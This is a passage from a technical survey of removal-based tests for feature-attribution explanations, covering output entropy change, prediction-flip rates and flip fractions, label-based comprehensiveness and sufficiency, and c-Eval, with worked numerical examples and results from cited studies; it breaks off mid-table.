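The entropy change rises until the model is undecided and then falls, so the strongest effect in the table gets the lowest score. The two inputs that illustrated saturation show the same pattern. The change in negative entropy is +0.083 for the input whose logit margin fell from 7 to 4, but −0.217 for the input whose margin fell from 1 to −2, because the model ended up fairly sure of the other class.

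The symmetry is sometimes useful. In the review "not bad", comprehensiveness gives a higher score to the explanation that selects only "not", because removing that word alone reverses the prediction. The entropy change gives a higher score to the explanation that selects both words, 0.368 compared with 0 for "not" alone, because only removing both words leaves the model without evidence. But a tester who saw only the zero would conclude that "not" had no effect on the model.

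With two classes, the probability of the original class determines the entropy, so the entropy change adds no information to the probabilities before and after removal. As long as both probabilities are above 0.5, the entropy change and the confidence drop have the same sign, but they weight inputs differently. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the entropy by 0.143, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.56 raises it by only 0.013, although the confidence drop is 0.04 in both cases.

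### More than two classes

Entropy becomes more informative when there are several rival classes. Suppose a model classifies a photograph of a cat, and masking the tufts on its ears has this effect:

| | cat | lynx | dog | fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The confidence drop for "cat" is zero and the prediction doesn't flip, but the entropy rises from 0.766 to 1.112. The tufts were the reason that "lynx" was the only serious rival. A formula that separates the original class from the rest shows where the rise comes from:

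H = h(p_c) + (1 − p_c) × H_rest

Here h(p_c) is the entropy of the two-way split between the original class and all other classes, and H_rest is the entropy of the other classes with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, the first term stays at 0.673, while the second rises from 0.093 to 0.439.

Whether this rise should count depends on what the attribution explains. If its scores are for the class "cat", a low score for the ear tufts is correct, and an entropy-based test would penalize the method for it. Shanklin and colleagues require the model score in their general formula to rise with support for the output being explained, and they hold the class fixed when scoring altered inputs. Negative entropy does not meet that condition, because it is just as high when the model is certain of another class. It fits better when the explanation is about the model's uncertainty.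 For ordinary class attributions, reporting the two terms of the formula separately at least separates changes among the rival classes from changes in the class itself.

Testers who want to detect any change in the output can measure the KL divergence between the outputs before and after removal, D(p(x)‖p(x′)). DFKI's catalogue lists KL divergence among the scores in use for removal tests. For the two-class reversal from 0.90 to 0.10, the KL divergence is 1.758, while the entropy change is zero. KL divergence is never negative, so testers cannot tell from it whether the model became more or less certain.

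### No label needed, and certainty about strange inputs

The entropy formula sums over all the classes, regardless of which one is correct or which one the model predicted. A tester can therefore compute it on unlabelled data and cannot make the coding mistake of following the wrong class after removal. Both advantages are small, because the confidence drop in the predicted class also needs no true labels, and entropy avoids the coding mistake only by ignoring which class each probability belongs to.

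That loss makes a fall in entropy hard to interpret. It can mean that the removed feature counted against the prediction, as when masking "difficult" in the film review raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.97 and lowers the entropy from 0.325 to 0.135. It can also mean that the model has become confident in a different class. Or the altered input may be so unlike the training data that the model's confidence means little. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), discussing the detection of abnormal inputs in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, note that neural networks can be overconfident.

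A blank input doesn't guarantee high entropy. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, searched for the input that gave each network's output the highest entropy. For two networks trained on handwritten digits, the uniform image that produced the highest entropy was close to all zeros. For two others, one of them trained on deliberately shifted pixel values, it was well away from zero.

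Tan used this result to build a removal test. The test replaces the highest-scoring pixels with pixels from the maximum-entropy image and tracks the entropy of the output. The argument against tracking the class's probability is that many inputs give a lower probability than a blank image does, so a low probability cannot stand for an absence of information. This is a fair criticism: a probability near zero usually means that the model has found evidence for something else. Tan's average scores, where higher means a greater loss of certainty, include random attributions as a baseline:

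| Network and dataset | Random scores | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Integrated gradients, maximum-entropy baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 0.010 | 0.272 | 0.321 |
| Convolutional, digits | 0.160 | 0.531 | 0.511 |
| ResNet18, small colour photographs | 0.322 | 0.383 | 0.445 |

On the first network, removing randomly chosen pixels had almost no effect, so even a modest rise in entropy was evidence for an explanation. On ResNet18, random scores reached 84% of the result for integrated gradients with a zero baseline, so a rise in entropy there is weak evidence unless it clearly exceeds the random figure. The replacement image is also constructed to have the highest entropy, so replacing every pixel produces that maximum whatever the explanation, and only the speed of the rise can distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

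### Attributing the entropy itself

An attribution can also explain the entropy itself. Watson and colleagues adapt Shapley values to do this by replacing the model's prediction with negative entropy. In their example, the outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. Ordinary Shapley values credit only X, because Z does not affect the expected outcome. The entropy version also credits Z, because Z determines how widely the outcome varies.

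They compare this with a version that uses the (negated) KL divergence from the full prediction to the prediction based on some of the features, instead of negative entropy. Its Shapley values add up to the divergence between the full prediction and the prediction with no features. For the fraudulent payment, that total would be 1.145. The entropy version's values would add up to −0.474. On balance, the evidence of fraud would get negative credit for information because it turned a nearly certain "no" into an uncertain "yes". Both totals are correct, but the first measures how far the features move the prediction, and the second measures how much they reduce its uncertainty.

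Watson and colleagues also show that the result of a removal test can depend on whether the tester averages entropies or probabilities. Suppose a tester replaces "not" in "not bad" with random words, and half of the replacements give a probability of 0.90 while the other half give 0.10. Each altered input has an entropy of 0.325, the same as the original input, so averaging the entropies gives a change of zero. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.50, which has an entropy of 0.693, a change of +0.368. The second calculation measures the model's uncertainty when the word is unknown. Watson and colleagues prove that the two results differ by a KL divergence, which is zero only when the missing features would not have altered the prediction. A tester who fills in features at random should therefore average the probabilities before computing the entropy, or state that the entropies were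 averaged instead.

The same arithmetic separates two kinds of uncertainty in an ensemble, a group of models that make predictions together. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data and is usually measured as the average entropy of the members' outputs. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the models have learned and is measured as the entropy of the averaged output minus that average entropy. If one member gives one of two classes a probability of 0.90 and another gives it 0.10, the averaged output has an entropy of 0.693, of which 0.325 is aleatoric and 0.368 epistemic. If both give it 0.50, the entropy is again 0.693, but all of it is aleatoric.

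Removing features can affect the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the uncertainty differently. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) tests attributions by blurring up to 2% or 5% of an image's pixels. It measures only epistemic uncertainty, on the grounds that blurring is itself likely to raise aleatoric uncertainty, which captures noise in the input.

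When a model has several linked outputs, the evaluator must also decide whether to add up their separate entropies or measure their joint entropy. Suppose a weather model predicts rain or no rain at noon and at one o'clock, and gives rain a probability of 0.5 each time. The separate entropies add up to 1.386 whether the two hours are independent or always have the same weather, but the joint entropy is 1.386 in the first case and 0.693 in the second. Koenen and colleagues show that a feature which affects only the link between outputs gets zero credit when an attribution method treats each output separately. They define Shapley values for the separate entropies, for each output's entropy given the earlier outputs, and for the joint entropy. A removal test that only added up the separate entropies would miss the same effect.

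### Entropy curves for images

*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski et al., 2021) introduces two removal measures for attributions of entropy. In one example, a classifier is unsure whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, and the attribution highlights a leash and a human hand. If the attribution is correct, these pixels confuse the model, and removing them should lower the entropy. Removing the pixels highlighted by an ordinary class attribution should raise it.

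The first measure, the entropy information curve (EIC), begins with a fully blurred image and reveals pixels, starting with those that contribute most to lowering the entropy. With x^i for the image after i pixels and 𝒳 for the set of test images,

EIC_i = (1/|𝒳|) Σ_x H(x^i) / H(x_blurred)

A good attribution makes the curve fall early, so a larger area over it is better. The second measure, the uncertainty reduction curve (URC), begins with the original image and blurs the pixels that contribute most to uncertainty:

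URC_i = (1/|𝒳|) Σ_x max_{r≤i} [ 1 − H(x^r) / H(x) ]

Suppose the model's output for an image starts with an entropy of 0.60, and three rounds of blurring change it to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. The reductions are 25%, 50% and 17%, but the curve shows 25%, 50% and 50% because the formula uses the largest reduction so far. The curve can never fall or go below zero, which favours rankings that briefly lower the entropy by luck. A random ordering would show how much of a score comes from such luck, but the published comparison of methods does not include one.

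Perez and colleagues evaluated classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and smiles, arched eyebrows and bags under the eyes in photographs of faces (CelebA). Their own method uses a generative model to find a similar image that the classifier assigns to the same class with almost no uncertainty. It then adds up the gradients of the entropy along a path of realistic images between the two. Some of the results were:

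| Method | Digits: area over EIC | Digits: URC at 5% | Smiles: area over EIC | Smiles: URC at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.993 | 0.021 | 0.231 | 0.015 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.998 | 0.508 | 0.354 | 0.085 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from the similar image | 0.999 | 0.872 | 0.600 | 0.215 |
| Generative method | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.737 | 0.389 |

On the digits, the EIC barely separates LIME from the best methods, while the URC separates them by more than 0.8. The result is clearer on the faces, where the generative method is ahead on both measures. On the digits, the generative method has no real advantage over integrated gradients with the same starting image, so the choice of that image accounts for much of the improvement there.

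The scores depend heavily on the blur. For each task, Perez and colleagues chose the weakest blur that maximised the model's uncertainty about fully blurred images. A much stronger blur produced images unlike the training data and lowered the measured performance of all the methods. Their table reports what they describe as the best measured performances, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how much uncertainty an attribution will explain under another blur.

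Other tests of uncertainty attributions use variance instead of entropy. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) remove the top-ranked features and track the variance of an ensemble's predictions, which for a classifier is the variance in the predicted class's probability. Variance detects disagreement between the members, so it is zero when every member gives each of two classes a probability of 0.50, even though entropy is then at its maximum. The same attributions can therefore rank differently under the two measures.

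### Entropy as a test of written reasoning

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, used entropy to test whether that reasoning accounts for the answer. They gave the reasoning C, without the original prompt P, to a separate reference model q and measured the entropy of q's answer A, written H_q(A | C). Like a sufficiency test, this keeps the explanation and removes the rest. Lower entropy means that the reasoning is enough to determine an answer. They used a separate model so that the reasoning would not be evaluated by the model that wrote it.

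They compared this with divergences that measure the effect of hiding part of the text from the model's own answer step. KL-Nec, D(p(A | P, C)‖p(A | P)), measures the effect of hiding the reasoning C and should be large if the model needs that reasoning. KL-DE, D(p(A | P, C)‖p(A | C)), measures the effect of hiding the prompt P and should be small if the reasoning contains everything relevant.

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues added hints to questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four other language models judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Entropy, which was lower for Qwen, ranked the two models in the same order, as did measures based on gradients. The difference in KL-Nec was also statistically significant,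 but in the wrong direction, since hiding the reasoning had less effect on Qwen, whose reasoning acknowledged the hint more often.

KL-DE had a different fault. On a model trained to repair faulty code, KL-DE depended strongly on how certain the model was of its answer, but it did not consistently rise or fall with that certainty. Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-DE partly reflects entropy itself. Their gradient measure of the same property varied much more smoothly, and they treat the gradient measures as primary in the rest of the study.

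The result is encouraging for entropy, but the check ranks only two models, and a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time. The significance test shows that the two models' entropy values differ, but not that entropy measures faithfulness. Low entropy also doesn't show that the reference model reached the same answer, or that the original model used its written reasoning. Jia and colleagues note the second limitation and treat necessity as a separate requirement.

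### Two other quantities called entropy

Explanation software often reports an entropy other than that of the model's output. The *Metrics* documentation page of BEExAI, a library for evaluating explanations of tabular models, defines "complexity" as the entropy of the attribution scores, treating each feature's share of the total attribution as a probability. For the film review, the shares of the absolute scores have an entropy of 1.185, against a maximum of ln 8 = 2.079 for eight words. Lower values mean that the explanation concentrates on fewer words.

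This number is calculated without altering the input, and it doesn't measure faithfulness. An explanation that gave all its credit to "genre" would have a complexity of zero, the best possible score, even if the model ignored the word. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, another evaluation library, use entropy as an example of a metric that may not capture the quality it was meant to measure, in this case the complexity of an explanation.

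The other quantity is the entropy of the image, or how much information it contains. According to DFKI's catalogue, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2019) plotted a model's performance against the entropy remaining in the altered image, whereas most testers use the number of pixels removed. This corrects for the fact that a thousand pixels of plain sky contain less information than a thousand pixels of a face. The image's compressed file size is used to approximate its entropy. Perez and colleagues plot both entropies in one graph, with the entropy of the model's output on the vertical axis and the information content of the image on the horizontal axis, so readers have to check the axis labels before comparing their curves with others.

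### How often testers report it

Published removal tests often report confidence changes and prediction flips together, but they seldom include output entropy. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) reports the average absolute change in the probability of air freight and the share of flipped predictions. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists five main metrics for its removal experiments: the true class's logit, margin and probability, the confidence in the original prediction, and the flip rate. DFKI's long list of output scores does not include entropy, and none of BEExAI's faithfulness metrics uses it. Studies that report the change in negative entropy alongside the confidence drop and the flip rate are hard to find, so there are few published values to compare a new result with.

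A tester who saves every class's probability for each input can calculate the entropy without running the model again. If only the original class's probability is saved, the tester can recover the entropy only for a two-class model, where it adds no information beyond that probability.

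## Counting changes in the predicted label

To count prediction flips, let ĉ(x) be the class the model predicts for x, and let x^(k) be x without its k top-ranked features. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Over N inputs,

flip rate at k = (1/N) Σ_x 1[ ĉ(x^(k)) ≠ ĉ(x) ]

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, use this rate with k = 1, so they remove only the single most important word. A higher rate counts as more faithful. Because one word is often too little to serve as an explanation, they also measure how much of the text they have to remove before the label changes. This is the flip fraction, from Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. For an input with n features,

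flip fraction = the smallest k/n for which ĉ(x^(k)) ≠ ĉ(x), or 1 if there is none

Here a lower value counts as more faithful. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) lists both measures among the usual tests of faithfulness. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) reports a count instead of a fraction. Its Flip@k is the smallest number of top-ranked tokens, up to a limit of k, whose removal changes the label.

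The single-word rate and the flip fraction can give opposite impressions of the same explanations. Chrysostomou and Aletras obtained these averages when they ranked words by attention weight multiplied by its gradient:

| Dataset | Average length in words | Flips after removing the top word | Flip fraction | Approximate words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, film-review sentences | 20 | 24.1% | 0.33 | 7 |
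| ADR, tweets about drug reactions | 22 | 6.0% | 0.77 | 17 |
| AG, news articles | 34 | 5.2% | 0.46 | 16 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 185 | 10.3% | 0.17 | 31 |
| MIMIC, hospital discharge summaries | 2,180 | 4.3% | 0.10 | 218 |

The last column multiplies the flip fraction by the average length. The hospital summaries have the worst single-word rate but the best flip fraction. One word in two thousand rarely changes the predicted label, and a tenth of the document is about 200 words, far more than a reader can take in as an explanation. A flip fraction is therefore easier to judge when the number of words is reported with it.

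### Searching for the first flip

In this invented example, a classifier gives the ten-word review "a slow start but the acting is superb and moving" a probability of 0.94 for "positive". The tester ranks the words by the absolute value of their scores and masks them one at a time.

| Words masked | Latest word masked | Probability of "positive" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.94 | positive |
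| 1 | superb | 0.81 | positive |
| 2 | moving | 0.58 | positive |
| 3 | acting | 0.46 | negative |
| 4 | slow | 0.57 | positive |
| 5 | but | 0.48 | negative |
| 6 | start | 0.45 | negative |

The label first changes after the tester masks three words, so the flip fraction is 3/10 = 0.3. Masking "slow", which counted against "positive", changes the label back, but the definition uses only the first change.

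This search can need one model run per word, but a tester can reduce the number of runs by checking the label only after every 5% of the text. In a ten-word review, 5% is half a word, so the tester still checks every word and the shortcut adds no error. In a 200-word review, the tester checks after every ten words and needs at most 20 runs on altered inputs instead of 200. If the label changes at word 41 and stays changed, the tester first sees the change at word 50 and reports 0.25 instead of 0.205. As long as the label stays changed, the shortcut never understates the result and overstates it by at most nine words, or 0.045. The average error is about half that if the first flip is equally likely at any word within a step.

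The error can be larger when the label changes back. A tester who checked the ten-word review only after every second word would see probabilities of 0.58, 0.57 and 0.45 and report a flip fraction of 0.6, twice the true value. The shortcut also gives every flip within the first 5% the same score of 0.05. This matters for long documents because some of the average flip fractions for the hospital summaries were as low as 0.01. Going back to test each word in the step before the observed flip takes at most nine more runs in the 200-word case, and it removes the error unless the label flipped and changed back between two earlier checks.

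Even an exact search finds only the first flip along one ranking. A smaller set of words, perhaps "superb" and "acting", might also change the label. Serrano and Smith would ideally have compared each ranking with the smallest set whose removal changes the decision, but ten words already have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and each further word roughly doubles that number. They therefore compared rankings with each other. If a second ranking flips the label with fewer removals, the set removed under the first ranking was not the smallest.

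They applied this to rankings by attention weight. They set the top weights in the last attention layer to zero rather than deleting words, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and reran the classification layer, which separated the effect of that attention layer from everything before it. In every model whose earlier layers mixed information between words, ranking by gradient flipped the prediction first on at least 1.6 times as many inputs as ranking by attention did. This is good evidence that attention was not the best available ranking, but it doesn't show that the gradient ranking was close to the best.

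The flip fraction also depends on how the model spreads information. Serrano and Smith found that flips came late in networks that processed the whole text in sequence, earlier in networks that combined only neighbouring words, and much earlier in networks that processed each word separately. A high flip fraction can therefore result from widely spread evidence rather than a poor ranking.

### What speaks for flips, and how far the probability must fall

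Flips measure changes in the model's decision, which is often what people affected by a model care about. They are also easier to understand: "Without these three words, the model would have called the review negative" is clearer than a fall of 0.48 in probability. The tester needs only the predicted label, so the measure works with a service that returns no probabilities. Recalibrating the model with temperature scaling doesn't change any flip measure, because it keeps the classes in the same order.

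The price is a threshold. After a flip, some other class is at least as probable as the original class, and the two probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. The original class therefore has a probability of at most 0.5, which gives

confidence drop at a flip ≥ p_c(x) − 0.5

An input that starts at 0.95 needs a drop of at least 0.45 to flip the label, while one that starts at 0.51 needs a drop of only 0.01, which almost any disturbance could cause. An explanation gets no credit for lowering the first input's probability to 0.55 but full credit for lowering the second's to 0.49. A flip rate can easily depend more on the borderline inputs in a dataset than on the explanations.

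With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, the label changes whenever the original class falls below 0.5. With three classes, the original class can fall to 0.40 and still be the most probable if the other two have 0.30 each. A flip can also occur while the original class gains probability, for instance when the output moves from 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 to 0.42, 0.45 and 0.13. Some two-class systems use a threshold other than 0.5. If a bank blocks payments with a fraud probability above 0.20, the label of a blocked payment flips when that probability falls to 0.20, so the tester has to count flips using the bank's rule instead of the most probable class.

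Removing random sentences shows how much of a flip rate comes from fragile predictions. For each document, Serrano and Smith removed the sentence with the highest attention weight and, separately, a randomly chosen sentence. Across four datasets, removing the top sentence changed the label when removing the random one did not in 7.6% to 12.2% of documents, and the reverse was much rarer. In 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the label. This surprised them because the models typically had ten or fewer sentences to weigh. They suggest that several sentences often carry the same signal, as when any one of them is enough to identify a question as being about sport. In such cases, an explanation that ranks one of these sentences highest counts the same in the flip rate as one that ranks an irrelevant sentence highest.

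Flips are also of little use when the model has very many possible outputs, as in translation, because almost any change to the input might alter the top-ranked output.

### Flips are not losses of accuracy

Many removal tests plot accuracy, the share of predictions that match the true labels. Let a be the share of inputs that removal turns from right to wrong, b the share it turns from wrong to right, and d the share it moves from one wrong class to another. Then

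fall in accuracy = a − b

flip rate = a + b + d

Suppose removal turns 20 of 100 predictions from right to wrong, 10 from wrong to right, and 4 from one wrong class to another. Accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, while the flip rate is 34%. The accuracy drop and the flip rate are equal only if every flip starts from a correct prediction.

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, used accuracy to test attributions for networks that infer a person's mental state from a brain scan. They set the highest-scoring points in each scan to zero, up to half of all its points, and recorded the share set to zero when accuracy first fell to chance. They computed each attribution for the person's actual mental state, even when the model predicted a different one.

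That choice suits a study of which brain activity helps a model find the right answer. Counting flips is better for testing faithfulness, because faithfulness concerns the predicted class, not the true label. Accuracy curves can also mislead, even when the model is linear.

### Inputs that never flip

If the label never changes during the search, the model must still assign the original class once every feature has been removed. The reverse doesn't hold, because the label can change partway through and then change back.

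Under the usual definition, an input whose predicted label never flips has a flip fraction of 1, whatever the explanation. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz give an example from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". Integrated gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Masking these three words lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.72, its lowest value, and masking two more raised it to 0.95. Because the label never flipped, the ranking got the worst possible score, even though it had found the words with the most effect.

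They then measured how common this is in BERT and RoBERTa, two related language models, trained as classifiers on each of four datasets. They masked words in the order given by integrated gradients until the label changed. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the average flip fraction, shown here as a percentage.

| Dataset | Never flips, BERT | Never flips, RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa |
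|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 35.0% | 35.5% | 49.1 | 45.5 |
| Wikipedia Toxic Comments | 9.0% | 86.0% | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Civil Comments | 88.0% | 94.0% | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Climate-change tweets | 5.5% | 14.0% | 67.8 | 72.2 |

The two models classify the Wikipedia comments about equally well, with F1 scores (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 90.3 and 90.7. Their fidelity differs by a factor of more than two because RoBERTa's label never changed on 86% of the inputs. About 91% of the comments in this dataset are not toxic, and masking words in a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic, so RoBERTa's low score partly reflects sensible behaviour. BERT changed its label on 91% of the inputs. Unless the sample was very different from the dataset, most of those changes were harmless comments being labelled toxic after some of their words were hidden,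 which is a strange result for a fidelity score to reward.

Serrano and Smith instead left inputs that never flip out of the analysis, which can reverse a result. These inputs add nothing to fidelity, so BERT's 30.4 comes entirely from the 91% of inputs that flipped, and their average flip fraction is 1 − 0.304/0.91, or about 0.67. The same calculation for RoBERTa gives 1 − 0.118/0.14, or about 0.16. BERT has the better score if the inputs that never flip count as 1, but RoBERTa has a much better score if they are left out. Neither average is a fair comparison, since the second covers a different set of comments for each model. RoBERTa's 14% probably includes many toxic comments, where masking a few insults is enough to flip the prediction.

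Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz conclude that flip-based scores can compare explanations of one model but not the interpretability of two models. Within one model, an input that never flips gives every explanation the same score, which favors none of them but reduces the differences between their average scores. If 86% of inputs never flip and two attribution methods differ by 0.30 on the rest, their overall averages differ by only 0.042. This may partly explain why Chan and colleagues found that flip measures were the worst of those they compared at separating real explanations from random ones.

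A tester can predict this problem by running the model on a fully masked input of typical length. If the model returns "not toxic", then comments with that prediction are the ones that may never flip. For each predicted class, a useful report gives the share of inputs that never flip, the average with those inputs set to 1, and the average without them.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency from labels alone

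Label changes can also replace probabilities in the two standard removal tests. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, scores each removal as follows:

label-based comprehensiveness at k = 1 if removing the top k changes the label, otherwise 0

label-based sufficiency at k = 1 if keeping only the top k preserves the label, otherwise 0

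Sun averages both metrics over many values of k and then over the dataset. Higher is better for both, whereas lower sufficiency is better in the probability-based version, so readers can easily misread a table that gives only the metric's name.

The average over k reflects later changes in the label, which the flip fraction ignores. In the ten-word review, suppose the label stays negative after the sixth word. Removal then changes the label at seven of the ten steps, so the average comprehensiveness is 0.7. If the label had stayed negative from the third word on, the average would have been 0.8, and the flip fraction would still have been 0.3.

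Sun used these scores to compare explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of longer phrases. Removing the top phrase pair deletes more text than removing the top word, which would give phrases an advantage on comprehensiveness, so Sun matched the number of distinct words removed. Single words then had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of twelve comparisons and word pairs in the other five, while phrase pairs did better on sufficiency.

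Evidence that occurs more than once is as much of a problem here as it is for probabilities. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, study networks that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. They alter parts of a graph at random and use the share of alterations that change the label:

sufficiency = exp(−share of label changes when altering everything outside the explanation)

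necessity = 1 − exp(−share of label changes when altering the explanation)

Their faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is zero if either is zero. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever a graph has at least one edge. For a triangle, a single edge is enough to support the answer, so an explanation that consists of one edge has a sufficiency of 1. Removing that edge leaves two others, so its necessity is 0, and so is its faithfulness. To get a necessity above zero in this case, the explanation has to include all three edges. (By these formulas, necessity cannot exceed 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, even when every alteration changes the label.)

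### c-Eval: changing the label without touching the explanation

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *c-Eval*, hold the features in an explanation fixed and look for the smallest change to the other features that alters the label. For an explanation e,

c-Eval(e) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖₂ for which x′ equals x on every feature in e and ĉ(x′) ≠ ĉ(x)

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. A larger value is better, because if the explanation contains the features that matter, the others should have to change a lot before the predicted label changes. c-Eval is therefore related to sufficiency, but it replaces a fixed removal method with a search for the smallest change that flips the label. It doesn't limit the size of that change, so inputs that keep their label under full masking can still get an informative score.

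A two-class linear model shows what the measure rewards. If the model's margin is m and feature i has weight w_i, then

c-Eval(e) = |m| / √( Σ_{i not in e} w_i² )

If the margin is 10 and two features have weights 3 and 4, holding the second feature fixed gives a c-Eval score of 10/3, or 3.33, and holding the first fixed gives 10/4, or 2.5. The second feature therefore scores as the better explanation, even if its current value is zero and it adds nothing to the margin. c-Eval suits attributions that describe how sensitive the model is to each feature, but it can penalise those that describe how much each feature contributed to the output.

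For neural networks, Vu and colleagues search with a modified version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, an algorithm for finding small changes that fool a classifier. The change it finds may be larger than the smallest one that would work, so a weak search makes an explanation look better than it is. In their first example, a network identifies a Bernese mountain dog, and LIME's explanation covers about 10% of the pixels. The explanation's c-Eval is 0.6297, compared with 0.6154 for a square of the same size in the centre of the image. Vu and colleagues present this order as expected, but a 2% gap on one photograph is weak evidence.

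A second experiment on the same photograph is more persuasive. LIME's explanation should become more reliable as it uses more altered copies of the image, and the c-Eval score rose as the number of copies increased from 100 to 1,000 and then to 4,000. It rose little from 4,000 to 10,000.

All such comparisons need explanations of the same size. Adding a feature to an explanation never lowers its c-Eval, because fewer features are left free to change. Vu and colleagues set c-Eval to infinity for an explanation containing the whole input. To compare results across images, they divide each score by the c-Eval of an empty explanation, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the label when every feature is free to change.

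## When the three measures disagree, and which to report

The confidence drop, the entropy change and the prediction flip can support opposite conclusions about an explanation, even when they come from the same pair of model runs. In the invented examples below, a classifier chooses between three classes, and the original class comes first in each list of probabilities. The entropy change is H(x′) − H(x), so a positive value means the output became more spread out.

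| Effect of removal | Before | After | Confidence drop | Entropy change | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction weakened | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.209 | no |
| Decision reversed | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | yes |
| Third class loses support | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 0 | −0.147 | no |
| Confidence gained | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.407 | no |
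| Narrow lead overturned | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.42, 0.50, 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.168 | yes |

When the prediction weakens, confidence falls and entropy rises, as a tester would expect after removing real evidence. The original class still leads by 0.05, so the prediction doesn't flip and the explanation gets no credit under a flip count. When the decision reverses, the top two classes exchange probabilities. The confidence drop is twice as large as in the first case and the label changes, but the entropy stays the same because it doesn't depend on which class has which probability.

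Removing features can reduce support for the third class without affecting the original class. An attribution for the original class's probability should then score those features near zero, and only the entropy change shows that they affected the output. If the model instead becomes more confident in the original class, the removed features had counted against it. A flip count can't distinguish this case from the weakened prediction, although only the weakened prediction supports an explanation that listed the features as evidence for the class.

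The measures disagree most in the narrow-lead case. Removing the features slightly raises the original class's probability and makes the model more certain overall, but the label changes because the second class gains more. The explanation then gets full credit under a flip-based score, even though the removed features had slightly lowered the original class's probability.

Averages over a dataset can hide these disagreements. *On Thin Ice* reports three figures for each way of altering its images: the share whose confidence falls below a threshold, the average drop over all images, and the average drop over those that stayed at or above the threshold. Suppose ten images start at a confidence of 0.90 and the threshold is 0.50. Removing the features in one explanation lowers five images to 0.10 and leaves the rest unchanged, while removing those in a second lowers all ten to 0.50. The average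 drop is 0.40 for both, but the flip rate is 50% for the first and zero for the second. Among the images that didn't flip, the average drop is 0 for the first and 0.40 for the second. This average is harder to compare between explanations because each leaves a different set of images unflipped.

### The attribution must explain the quantity the test measures

Some conflicts arise because the attribution explains one quantity and the test measures another. Take a model with two features, a and b, and two classes with these logits:

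A = 3a + 2b

B = 3a + 1

With a = b = 1, the logits are 5 and 4, and the model gives A a probability of 0.731. Setting each feature to zero in turn has these effects:

| Feature removed | Fall in A's logit | Confidence drop | Entropy change | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0 | 0 | no |
| b | 2 | 0.462 | 0 | yes |

An attribution for A's logit should assign 3 to feature a and 2 to feature b. This explanation is correct, but it scores zero if a tester removes the top-ranked feature and measures the confidence drop, because a adds the same amount to both logits and so doesn't affect the choice between the classes. An attribution for the margin, A − B = 2b − 1, assigns 0 to a and 2 to b, and it does well on both confidence drop and flips. Entropy change can't distinguish the two features, because removing a leaves the probabilities unchanged and removing b only swaps them.

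Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, make a similar argument against using accuracy as the indicator in removal tests. An attribution usually concerns the score of one class, whereas accuracy depends on which class scores highest. Their counterexample is a linear model with three classes and two features, both equal to 1. The first feature adds 2, √6 and √5 to the three logits, and the second adds 1 to the first logit only. The logits are therefore 3, 2.45 and 2.24, and the model correctly chooses the first class. The first feature contributes more to that class, but masking it leaves logits of 1, 0 and 0, so the prediction stays correct. Masking the second feature leaves 2, 2.45 and 2.24, so the model wrongly chooses the second class.

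Wang and Wang conclude that removal tests should track the class's score instead of accuracy. The objection applies equally to flips, since any loss of accuracy on a correctly classified input is a flip. But their remedy works only if the score is the logit, as it is in their paper. Converting their example to probabilities gives these results:

| Feature masked | Fall in first class's logit | Confidence drop | Entropy change | Flip |
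|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −0.087 | −0.069 | no |
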